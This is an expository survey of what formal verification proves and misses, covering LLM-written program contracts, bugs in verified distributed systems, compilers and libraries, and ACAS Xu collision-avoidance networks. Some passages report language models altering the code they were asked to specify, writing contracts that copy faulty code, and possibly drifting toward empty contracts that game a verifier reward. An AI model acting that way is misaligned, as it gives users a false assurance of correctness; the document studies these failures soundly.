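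Lahiri's method takes an input with a known correct output, alters the output, and checks whether the contract rejects the result, so it needs no changed programs. The contract for common elements scored 0.6. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score to train language models that write contracts. Its running example is a method that returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. The table shows which of four wrong outputs each of three contracts rejects. The first contract has a precondition that the array is not empty. The second has no precondition and requires the result to be in the array only when the array is not empty.

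| Array | Wrong output | Result is at least every element | Result is also in the array | Result is also −1 for an empty array |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| empty | 99 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Score | | 1/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |

The middle contract is weak by DafnyCert's definitions because it allows any result for an empty array. Adding a precondition that the array is not empty would make it strong, since a non-empty array has exactly one largest value. Its score here would still be 3/4, because a contract doesn't restrict the result when the caller violates the precondition. The fairer verdict depends on whether the designer wants the method to handle empty arrays, and neither tool is given that information. Huang and colleagues measure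 completeness relative to the program, so a contract that required the −1 would get a full score even if the −1 were a bug.

The suites average about 12 wrong outputs per program, so a contract can reject all of them and still allow other wrong ones. The supposedly correct outputs can be wrong too. Lahiri found a copying error in Dafny-Synthesis, where a test gave the cube of 5 as 25.

### Separate scores for inputs and outputs

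A single score does not show what to repair. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. A language model wrote a contract for it that had a mutation score of 0.36, which does not identify either of the contract's two faults. The postcondition is too weak because it lets "a" become any capital letter, and the precondition is too strict because it excludes characters such as "+" that the method handles correctly.

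Spec-Harness therefore reports four scores. Two measure how many correct outputs the postcondition accepts and how many altered outputs it rejects. The other two measure how many usable inputs the precondition accepts and how many inputs that crash the method it rejects. An acceptance or rejection counts only if the verifier proves it.

The precondition scores matter because verification alone doesn't discourage overly strict preconditions. Houdini, an older tool without a language model, proposes many clauses and deletes those that the verifier refutes. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory ones accumulate. Houdini's contracts verified for 94% of the methods in one benchmark, well ahead of every language model. But in 90.7% of its verified contracts that had a postcondition, the precondition rejected every usable test input.

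A less extreme version of this can also pass DafnyCert. If a precondition admits only one input, the contract can easily allow exactly one output for every valid input, which makes it strong by definition. The first of the precondition scores would detect such a precondition.

Spec-Harness can also miss errors. It normally uses five input-output pairs per method, and if none of them reaches a branch of the code, a wrong clause about that branch goes undetected. Misu and colleagues also asked two experienced Java programmers to judge 100 contracts. The combined postcondition score matched their verdict on 67, and most of the mismatches came from overly strict preconditions, which the score doesn't cover.

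### Contracts written by language models

Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 verified contracts, nearly all from six language models and the rest from Houdini and another older tool. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and more than half of those had no annotations at all. In another 5.6%, the model had altered the code it was supposed to describe. Only 35.6% of the contracts both accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the altered ones.

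Showing coding agents the four scores while they worked improved their contracts. On one benchmark, OpenAI's Codex produced a verified contract that met both thresholds on 75% of tasks, up from 60%, measured on tests it had not seen. Claude Code also improved, from 52% to 62%, but the share of its contracts that verified at all fell from 86% to 74%. A more demanding postcondition is harder to prove within a budget of ten tool calls.

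The difficulty of proof also complicates the results of Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*. They asked six models, the newest from late 2025, to specify 164 small programming tasks in the language of the proof assistant Rocq. A specification passed if a model could prove that it accepted every correct test case and could not prove that it accepted any wrong one. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 46 tasks. But when the same model had to prove that specifications written by experts accepted the correct cases, it succeeded on only 50. Its low score therefore reflects the difficulty of the proofs at least as much as the quality of the specifications. No specification that accepted all the correct cases was found to accept a wrong one, but this result often relied on the model's own judgement that a wrong case would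 fail.

Those models saw working reference code, but people usually verify a program because it might be wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested that situation with 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. Three models received the task description and the code, with no warning that the code might be faulty, and wrote a contract. If the program is wrong, verification should fail against a contract that follows the task description.

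Each model produced such a contract for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. Many of the others had syntax errors or misstated the task. Across the three models, 185 contracts let a wrong program pass verification. Of these, 74 were too weak to exclude the wrong behaviour. The other 111, which Wang and colleagues call misled, followed the faulty code instead of the task.

These counts depend on an automatic classification that used up to 40 test cases per contract and agreed only moderately with human judgement. It could not classify 42% of the valid contracts from GPT-5.5, some of which may have been right. The models also ran with their reasoning mode switched off. A quarter is therefore probably a low estimate of what such models can do, but misled contracts are a problem however common they are. A search for second programs may not expose them, because a misled contract can be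 strong.

Contracts that copy the code can be easier to verify. On the 500 correct programs, contracts verified more often when the models were given only the code (22.7%) than when they were also given the task description (18.5%). One task is to count the cells at stage n of a diamond that grows step by step, and the program computes 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied this formula into the postcondition. The proof was immediate, and it would have been just as easy if the formula had been wrong. Given the description as well, GPT-5.5 wrote the step-by-step definition, which is closer to the task, but the verifier could not prove that the program's formula agrees with it.

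Repeated repair has mixed effects for the same reason. Wang and colleagues let the models revise their contracts over several rounds using the verifier's error messages, which raised the success rate on correct programs from 18.5% to 24.3%. On wrong programs, GPT-5.5 had more faithful contracts after the first round than after later ones. An error message there may mean that the contract has exposed a bug in the program, and a model that treats it as a fault in the contract will revise the wrong thing.

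### Training against a verifier

If an empty contract verifies more easily than an informative one, a model trained to satisfy a verifier might drift towards empty contracts. Huang and colleagues gave zero reward to trivial contracts such as "ensures true" because these could otherwise earn more than a meaningful attempt that fails to verify. But they do not report a run without this rule, so their experiment does not show how far a model would have drifted.

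The runs they do report give little sign of drift. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using rewards for code that compiles and verifies, but none for rejecting wrong outputs. Its completeness score still rose from 17.8% to 19.1%, compared with 22.2% with the full reward. A 7-billion-parameter model instead received a reward for contracts at least as strong as a reference contract. Its code verified more often on both test sets, while its completeness fell from 18.2% to 17.6% on one and rose from 13.8% to 14.7% on the other.

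The completeness score also detects drift poorly, because it includes contracts that fail to verify. With the full reward, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 24.3% for completeness although only 10.4% of its contracts verified, so more than half of the score must come from contracts that did not verify. The average could have hidden a loss of content in the verified ones. Houdini, which does not learn, remains the clearest case of a search against a verifier that ends in contracts with almost no content.

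### Strong specifications and right ones

Changing the ladder method's postcondition to "the result is 0" would make it strong, because it would allow only one output for each input. The harness would verify, but every program that met the contract would return the wrong answer for any ladder that needs another rung. Silva and colleagues found a real example in Dafny-Synthesis, where a specification allows a single output for each input. They read the task and confirmed that this output differs from the one the task describes. The benchmark labels the specification weak, which is fair as a description of how well it matches the task, although the specification is strong in the sense used here.

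Ambiguous instructions can easily produce such a specification. Lahiri discusses a task that asks for duplicates to be removed from an array. The intended result drops every value that occurs more than once, so 1, 2, 2, 3 becomes 1, 3. GPT-4 interpreted the task as keeping one copy of each value, which gives 1, 2, 3. A contract could specify the output exactly under either reading, and DafnyCert would certify both contracts as strong.

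A weak specification may be correct. Once the contract for common elements uses "if and only if", it allows both 4, 5 and 5, 4 for the arrays in Lahiri's test, and Lahiri regards either order as acceptable. DafnyCert would still classify the contract as weak because it allows two different sequences for one input. Making it strong would mean prescribing an order that nobody asked for and rejecting good programs that use another. The 3,323 weak specifications are therefore not all faulty. A certificate of weakness proves a fault only where the task has a single correct answer, as the ladder does.

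Even so, a certificate of weakness gives the designer an input and two outputs that the contract allows for it. Someone who knows what the method is for can judge whether both outputs are acceptable. A certificate of strength contains no such pair, so a contract that prescribes one wrong output can be certified as strong without anyone having looked at an output.

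## Verified software that failed outside its specification

The methods in those benchmarks take an input and return an output. Larger programs also depend on networks, disks and operating systems, and a proof has to assume something about each. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in three such verified programs, which all keep copies of data on several servers. IronFleet and Verdi make the group of servers behave like a single machine that survives crashes. Chapar guarantees causal consistency, which means anyone who can see a reply can also see the message it answers.

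The researchers read the code and specifications, and ran the servers while a tool duplicated network packets and interrupted disk writes. When they found a bug in one system, they checked the other two for it. They found 16 bugs. The developers confirmed every reported problem but disputed whether one was a bug.

| Where the bug lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The shim layer, unverified code that connects the verified code to the network and the disk | 11 | A crash at the wrong moment erases saved data |
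| The verification tools | 3 | A build tool reports success after the prover has crashed |
| The specification | 2 | No property requires a request to take effect only once |

### Missing and mistaken properties

If a network loses a server's reply, the client sends its request again, and the server may receive "add 1 to the counter" twice. IronFleet's code detects such duplicates. Fonseca and colleagues switched the detection off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. They then combined IronFleet's specification with the one for its bundled counter application, and proved that the combined specification allowed a single operation to change the counter to any value.

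IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew the specification did not guarantee that each request executes exactly once. They had proved linearizability, a standard correctness condition for replicated systems, which, as they understood the term, does not require this. An application could also filter out duplicates itself. Fonseca and colleagues answer that applications generally expect the library to do so. Both sides agree that the specification allows duplicate execution, but they disagree about what was intended, so whether IronFleet has a gap depends on whose intention counts. The developers added a comment to the code to warn users.

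The second specification bug was in a test program for Chapar. The program was meant to check that anyone who sees the post "Uploaded" also sees the photo, but its assertion checked the post again instead of the photo, so the assertion could never fail.

Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Verified Code*, found several more mistakes like this at Amazon. Engineers there had verified aws-c-common, a library of basic data structures on which other Amazon software relies, with 169 small proofs that each cover one function. Priya and colleagues spent a year adapting the proofs to two other tools. Some of the errors they found were at least two years old:

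- The definition of a valid buffer used the buffer's length where it should have used its capacity. A buffer that claimed room for 100 bytes but had no memory at all counted as valid.
- One check ran only if a position lay below one limit and also above a higher one, so it never ran. Amazon's coverage report showed that the line had not executed, but apparently nobody noticed.
- A function multiplies two numbers and reports an error if the result is too large. Its postcondition tested whether *adding* them would overflow. The proof succeeded because it allowed only two values for one of the factors, and the postcondition happened to hold for both.

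Amazon corrected the last of these by using the verifier's built-in overflow test. But when engineers compile the library for the verifier, the same built-in also replaces the library's multiplication. The corrected proof therefore compares the built-in with itself and checks none of the code that customers run.

Priya and colleagues found the buffer error when they allowed memory allocation to fail, and the multiplication error when they removed the restriction on the inputs. Their report led Amazon to review all its proofs of this type, which uncovered many similar errors. Testing a specification by running the same properties under different assumptions takes little work, although it can't reveal a missing property.

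Priya and colleagues report no new bugs in the library itself, but an appendix describes a function that may wrongly report that a block of zeros contains a nonzero value, because it breaks one of C's rules about pointers. The original verifier did not check that function because the build had replaced it with a substitute. They do not know whether the fault affects production code.

### Assumptions about the surroundings

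Most of the shim-layer bugs came from ordinary misunderstandings. Verdi's server treated each read from the network as a whole request, and crashed when it received only part of one. It also deleted its old snapshot of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost both. Chapar sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets, but its algorithm required a reliable network. One duplicated packet could overwrite a newer value with an old one, after which a client could see a reply but not the request it answered.

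Chapar's developers responded that causal consistency is guaranteed if the communication assumptions hold. That is true, and it is all the theorem establishes. Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. A crashed server gives no wrong answers, and neither Verdi nor Chapar aimed to prove that servers keep responding. Even a perfect shim layer would have left that property unproved.

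CompCert, a verified C compiler, has a proof that if it succeeds in compiling a program, and the program does nothing that C leaves undefined, the machine code behaves as the source code prescribes. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. Those 11 were in its unverified front end, and they found none in the verified optimisation passes.

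Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examine what else the theorem depends on. Its proof is in Coq, a proof assistant in which people have found about one critical bug a year. A translator turns the Coq code into the programming language OCaml, where it runs together with handwritten code. Monniaux and Boulmé show that the handwritten code can contradict what Coq has been told about it. In their example, someone declares in Coq that an external function returns at least 3, then supplies an OCaml function that returns 0. Coq can then prove that a test of the result always gives "true", although the running program gives "false". They found no such declarations in CompCert, and they think it highly unlikely that an accidental Coq bug would let a wrong optimisation through.

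Other projects assume much more. An Ethereum Foundation review lists the assumptions behind Lean proofs for SP1, a virtual machine. The proofs cover separate components, and one assumption is that the mechanism connecting them is correct.

### Fuzzing a verified compression library

In early 2026, AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. They also proved theorems about the new version, called lean-zip. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, presents the main theorem, which is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original. The AI chose the size limit because it was enough to complete the proof, not for any reason to do with compression.

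*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. A Claude agent received the code without its theorems or documentation, so that it would not know the code had been verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs, for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 executions, they found no memory fault in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere.

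One bug was in the archive parser, about which no theorems had been proved. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and the parser requests that much memory without checking this against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file with a recorded content size of several exabytes therefore crashes the program.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every Lean program while it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is the largest 64-bit number, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and then lets the program read far more data into that space. Every version of Lean up to that date had this bug, and a 156-byte file could trigger it in lean-zip.

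The main theorem would not have ruled out either bug even if it had covered the archive code. It concerns data that lean-zip itself has compressed, whereas an attacker can send any file. On its own, it would even hold for a pair of functions that return their input unchanged. The absence of memory faults is partly due to the Lean language, which prevents many of them without any theorem about compression.

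### Proofs that did not run

Two of the three tool bugs in the 2017 study could make an incorrect program appear verified. One bug caused the verifier to report that files had passed if a user interrupted it. The other was in IronFleet's build tool, which stopped reading the verifier's output at the line reporting no errors and missed the later line reporting that the prover had crashed, so it accepted programs that asserted "false". This could happen in practice because the distribution combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, and the prover crashed every time it started.

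A dispute over libcrux, a cryptographic library from Cryspen, concerns proofs that the build skipped by design. On 5 February 2026, Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and two related libraries. In one, a 32-bit message counter returns to zero when it overflows, so the software reuses numbers that it must never encrypt with twice.

Cryspen replied a week later that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code", in a statement quoted in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*. Cryspen said one vulnerability was in an unverified wrapper and another was in fallback code for a platform-specific operation. It added that it would be very interested in any bug that verification should have caught. Symbolic Software objects that Cryspen ignored four of the six vulnerabilities known by then, including the counter.

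Symbolic Software then reported three errors in the formal material for ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on encryption keys:

1. The specification of a step called decompression rounds incorrectly. The step multiplies a number by 3,329 and divides by 2ᵈ, where d depends on the kind of data. To round to the nearest whole number, it should add half the divisor before dividing, but the specification adds 1,664 whatever d is. For d = 1, the input 1 should give 1,665 and the specification gives 2,496.
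2. The specification of encryption leaves out a conversion, so it adds numbers in two incompatible formats.
3. A lemma states that certain 12-bit values, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit into one bit.

The specification is plainly wrong, but Symbolic Software overstates the first error by saying that it affects every input at all five values of d. For d = 11, the extra 640 in the sum changes the result for only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs.

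In the first two cases the program itself is correct. A full proof attempt would have failed and exposed the mismatch, but the build settings made the proof checker accept the relevant modules without proof. The false lemma went undetected for the same reason, and no automated run ever enabled the full check. Cryspen's documentation still listed the modules as verified.

Cryspen's sentence is defensible in that none of the three errors makes the program compute a wrong result. But it misleads readers about what "verified code" includes, since nobody had completed the proofs for these modules. A user who relied on the documentation would have had working code without a guarantee that it was correct.

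### Bugs inside the proved boundary

Fonseca and colleagues searched the verified systems for more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols, the most intricate part of each system. For comparison, they sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn that the counts are not directly comparable, because the unverified systems had far more features and users. Still, finding no protocol bugs after so long a search is good evidence that the proofs worked.

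*Keel* (2026) provides a closer comparison by testing Keel, a verified checker for certificates that accompany small programs loaded into the Linux kernel, against an existing unverified checker. Keel's developers gave both checkers about 64 million altered certificates. Keel never crashed, hung or misused memory, while the tests exposed five listed bugs and some further failures in the unverified checker.

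Fonseca and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. A verified component can violate a verified property only if its code contains a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, hides it. IronFleet already had a mistake of the second kind, so seven lines of faulty code would have been enough to violate a verified property undetected. Redundancy protects only the properties that somebody wrote down.

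One of Verdi's bugs is hard to attribute to either the verified or the unverified code. A function generated from verified code calls itself once for each missing log entry, and with enough missing entries it runs out of stack memory. The function computes the right list, but the proof does not cover how much memory this takes.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

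The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Each has small test programs that pass an input to some of the library's functions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems state that 239 of these test programs exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

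This is a great improvement on fuzzing the same entry points. The 105 million runs on lean-zip were too few to cover even the 4.3 billion possible four-byte inputs. But the property does not constrain the output, so an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it. The theorems also leave out library functions that the test programs never call, and cover only single-threaded programs.

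The theorems also assume that a model of a RISC-V processor and of the Linux environment is accurate. Most phones and laptops use other kinds of processor, for which a compiler produces different machine code that the theorems do not cover. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that verifying compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler. The models of the processor and of Linux must still be trusted, and Keles wants people to stop speaking of "formally verified software" and name the properties they have verified.

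A processor model can itself have bugs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof about the compiled code of xv6, a small operating system. The kernel has 8,725 machine instructions, and the proof is about 1.6 million lines long. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the RISC-V model that the proof relied on. The theorems also assume a particular rule for the order in which processors see each other's memory operations, so they do not apply to a chip that follows a looser rule.

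### Margins inside the model

Verdi shows how far a margin in a model can differ from the real one. Its verified model has no limit on packet size or stack memory, so in the model a server can miss any number of requests and still return without causing trouble.

On real machines, a server that had missed about 200 requests needed an update too large for the receiving buffer, and a server crashed. At about 2,500 missed requests, the leading server could not send the update and stopped answering clients. With both problems fixed, a gap of more than 500,000 requests exhausted the leading server's stack. The proof, which was the same throughout, gave no indication of these limits.

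The transfer condition from the first section gives no protection here. The distance between two runs depends only on the quantities in the model, so it is zero if the runs differ only in whether the stack overflows. Both runs then have the same margin against the specification, even though one crashes. The depth D of the gap is therefore at least that margin. If such a crash could accompany any run in the model, no run has a margin above D.

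Size limits can be just as misleading. The file that crashed lean-zip was 156 bytes long, more than a billion bytes below the limit in the main theorem. Staying far below that limit protects only against oversized inputs, and the file's size did not cause this crash.

Engineers can still look for false assumptions directly. The interface code in the 2017 study was typically a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of all the unverified parts the proofs relied on. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for the specifications, the tools and this interface code, but not for the verified code. The tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs. They missed the stack overflow because none of them measured how much memory the verified code used.

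## Aircraft collision avoidance: networks checked property by property

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises a drone when to turn to stay clear of another aircraft, the intruder. In 2017, researchers proved several properties of neural networks designed to replace the system's decision table. Five years later, other researchers showed in simulation that the same networks could steer a drone into an intruder's path.

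These networks were research prototypes. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the ACAS X family of systems, which includes ACAS Xu, an optimised table determines the advisories. Researchers have explored neural networks as a way to compress that table. The simulated collisions are therefore not evidence about the fielded system.

### From a table to 45 networks

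Each second, the system gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one 3 degrees. The choice depends on seven inputs:

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| θ | direction of the intruder, measured anticlockwise from the drone's heading | −π to π |
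| ψ | heading of the intruder relative to the drone's | −π to π |
| v_own | speed of the drone | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| τ | time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation | nine values, 0 to 100 s |
| a_prev | previous advisory | five values |

The table holds a score for each advisory at 120 million combinations of these inputs. Its 600 million scores take up more than 2 GB, too much for certified aircraft computers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a 2.4 MB neural network to approximate the scores. It took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory, so they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of τ and previous advisory.

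Each small network takes the other five inputs and returns five scores. It has six hidden layers of 45 units each, or 50 each in the version other researchers tested. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

Julian and colleagues compared the networks with the table in 10 million simulated encounters. They counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. The probability of one was 1.451 in 10,000 with the networks and 1.472 in 10,000 with the table. Compressing the table into networks did not make the system less safe on average, but simulations cannot show how the networks behave on untested inputs.

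### The ten properties

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed a method for proving that a property holds for every input in a region. Their program, also called Reluplex, searches for an input that violates the property. If we fix which units have positive sums, the network is a linear function, and a standard algorithm called simplex can decide whether such an input exists. However, a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of positive and non-positive sums.

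Reluplex avoids trying every combination of positive and zero cases by letting units temporarily break their rule during the search. It then repairs the units one at a time, and considers a unit's two cases separately only after repairing it five times. If the search rules out every case, the property holds. However, the program works with rounded numbers, so Katz and colleagues do not consider its proofs fully guaranteed.

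They tested ten properties, of which these are two. The lowest score determines the advisory.

- Property 3: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the drone, the network does not advise clear of conflict. In symbols, if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then the score for clear of conflict is not the lowest.
- Property 5: when a nearby intruder approaches from the left, the advisory is strong right. In symbols, if 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400, 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4, −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005, 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400 and 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400, then the score for strong right is the lowest. This concerns only the network for τ = 0 and a previous advisory of clear of conflict.

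| Property | Networks tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant and much slower intruder, the score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 ran out of time |
| 2. In the same situation, clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| 3. As above | 42 | all proved |
| 4. If a slower intruder is directly ahead and moving away, the advisory is not clear of conflict | 42 | all proved |
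| 5. As above | 1 | proved |
| 6. For an intruder far enough away, the advisory is clear of conflict | 1 | proved |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | ran out of time |
| 8. With a large vertical separation after a weak left, the advisory is weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | violated |
| 9. For a nearby intruder after a weak right, the advisory is strong left | 1 | proved |
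| 10. For a distant intruder after a strong left, the advisory is clear of conflict | 1 | proved |

The violations of property 2 were acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, and the property had ruled this out. The violation of property 8 was a real error, because the network disagreed with the table on that input. Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining.

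Six of the ten properties (1, 2, 6, 7, 8 and 10) guard against unnecessary turns. The others seem to be about avoiding collisions, but properties 3 and 5 cover situations where a turn may come too late to prevent a near mid-air collision. Under property 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 ft apart and closing at about 1,940 ft/s or more. If they are at the same altitude, they will be within 500 ft of each other in at most about 0.7 seconds, and a turn of 3 degrees per second cannot prevent that. The property also accepts a turn in either direction. Under property 5, the aircraft are already less than 500 ft apart with no vertical separation, so the near mid-air collision has happened, though turning right may still prevent an actual collision.

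### Local robustness

Katz and colleagues also tested how much the inputs can change before the advisory changes. They call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same advisory for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, meaning that no component of x′ differs from the corresponding component of x by more than δ.

The test used five arbitrary inputs to one network and distances (δ) of 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1. For three of the inputs, the advisory stayed the same at every distance tested. For the other two, it stayed the same up to 0.025 but not up to 0.05.

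For training, Julian and colleagues rescaled every input so that its range had length 1. If the tests used the same scale, a δ of 0.1 allows the distance to change by about 6,000 ft and the angles by 36 degrees. These are large changes, but local robustness requires only that the advisory stay the same. A network that always advised "clear of conflict" would be locally robust at every input, for every δ, even though it would never prevent a collision.

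### Open loop and closed loop

All these tests are open-loop, meaning they examine single calculations by a network. Whether two aircraft collide depends on the closed loop, in which the network gives an advisory, the drone turns, both aircraft move, and a second later their new positions become the next inputs. The system is meant to ensure that, from any starting position, the aircraft do not come within 500 ft of each other while at the same altitude. This is a closed-loop property, and it is not among the ten properties tested.

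Katz and colleagues were aware of the difference. They suggested combining their method with others to verify that following the advisories avoids collisions. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that such a proof was still missing.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to supply one. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone keeps a constant speed and follows every advisory exactly and immediately. A real system would have to cope with much more, but it should at least be safe under these conditions.

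Their method starts from the near mid-air collisions and works backwards:

1. Divide all possible near mid-air collisions into cells according to the drone's position and heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Cells of 500 ft, 1.5 degrees and 100 ft/s, combined with the five previous advisories and two kinds of vertical motion, give 1,267,200 cases.
2. For each case, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier if the drone was following that previous advisory. The assumptions make this calculation exact.
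3. Round these earlier states to a grid and run the networks on them. Keep only the states for which a network gives the advisory in question, since the others could not have led to this collision.
4. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart in one of the remaining states, they are outside the system's range, where every encounter begins. The search has then found a complete path to a near mid-air collision. Otherwise, go back another second from each remaining state.
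5. If no case leads back to a valid start, the system with rounded inputs is safe. If one does, replay the encounter from that start with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft now miss each other, use smaller cells and search again.

The search usually found a failure of the original system in less than a minute. In one failure, both aircraft are at the same altitude and the intruder is 61,462 ft away, behind the drone and to its left. The drone flies at 114 ft/s and the intruder at 1,100 ft/s. Based on these figures, they would pass about 4,260 ft apart if both flew straight.

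For the first seven seconds the advisory is "clear of conflict". Then, at a distance of 54,540 ft, it changes to "weak right". The drone keeps turning right through almost 90 degrees, which takes it back into the intruder's path. After 61 seconds the aircraft are 254 ft apart.

None of the ten properties covers the inputs at any moment of this encounter. The drone is too slow for properties 1 to 4, and the intruder is too fast for property 5. Property 6 requires almost opposite headings, and the remaining four apply to networks for other values of τ. A network could therefore satisfy all ten properties and still cause this near mid-air collision.

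The encounter is unusual because the intruder is travelling at close to the speed of sound, almost ten times as fast as the drone, but both speeds are within the range the networks were designed for. When Bak and Tran drew starting positions and speeds at random from the full range, about 17 in 1.5 million encounters at the same altitude ended in a near mid-air collision. Random simulation missed the more extreme failures. In 150 million such runs, the fastest drone to fail was flying at 452 ft/s, while the backward search found a failure at 882 ft/s.

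Bak and Tran obtained a proof for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof applies only to a system that rounds its inputs before running the networks. They also checked the separation only once a second, so two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,400 ft/s could in principle pass through the danger zone between checks. They found another failure of the original system at 964 ft/s, slightly below the speed range covered by the proof.

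### Why the margins gave no protection

By the transfer condition, a margin protects the designer only if it exceeds the depth of the gap. Once Reluplex has proved a property of a fixed network, no change to the inputs can make the property fail, so its margin is infinite whether an encounter ends safely or in a near mid-air collision. The gap is therefore infinitely deep, and no margin can exceed it.

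The local robustness margins are finite, but they measure the distance to a change of advisory, which may be what the drone needs. In the encounter above, the advisory remained weak right for 47 consecutive seconds while the drone turned into danger. A large local margin at one of those moments would have meant only that small changes to the inputs would not change the bad advice.

Nearly identical situations in the air can also be far apart as network inputs. In another of Bak and Tran's encounters, the drone flies at 111 ft/s and the intruder at 390 ft/s. Shortly before the near mid-air collision, the intruder crosses the line directly behind the drone, and θ jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The advisory switches from weak left to strong right at the same moment, and Bak and Tran think the jump probably caused the failure. The aircraft have barely moved, but one input has changed by its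 entire range. A local robustness test just to one side of the line would not include the nearly identical situations on the other side.

### Deriving the properties from the purpose

An open-loop check can establish safety if a proof connects it to the closed loop. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer start with a set of advisories for each situation and a proof that any controller restricted to those advisories will keep the aircraft apart indefinitely. They then check that the network's advisory is always in that set.

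They applied this to prototype networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend, for intruders in level flight. They checked one case for each of the eight possible previous advisories other than clear of conflict, and found two safe and six unsafe. In one unsafe case, the network advises a climb and then reverses to a descent, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. However, the check did not cover clear-of-conflict advisories, so a network that gave only those would have passed.

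Another approach is to keep the parts of the table that the network gets wrong. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues did this for two simplified collision-avoidance systems in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). In their best designs, the network reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and a small lookup table supplied the rest. The combination agrees with the full table at every grid point, so the full table completely specifies the combination's behavior at those points. This agreement doesn't establish whether the table keeps the aircraft apart, or what happens between grid points.

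The ten properties have become a standard test of verification software. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes them as 186 combinations of property and network, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. In 2017, Reluplex averaged 2.7 hours for each of its 41 proofs of property 1. Proving these properties faster still does not establish whether the aircraft collide.

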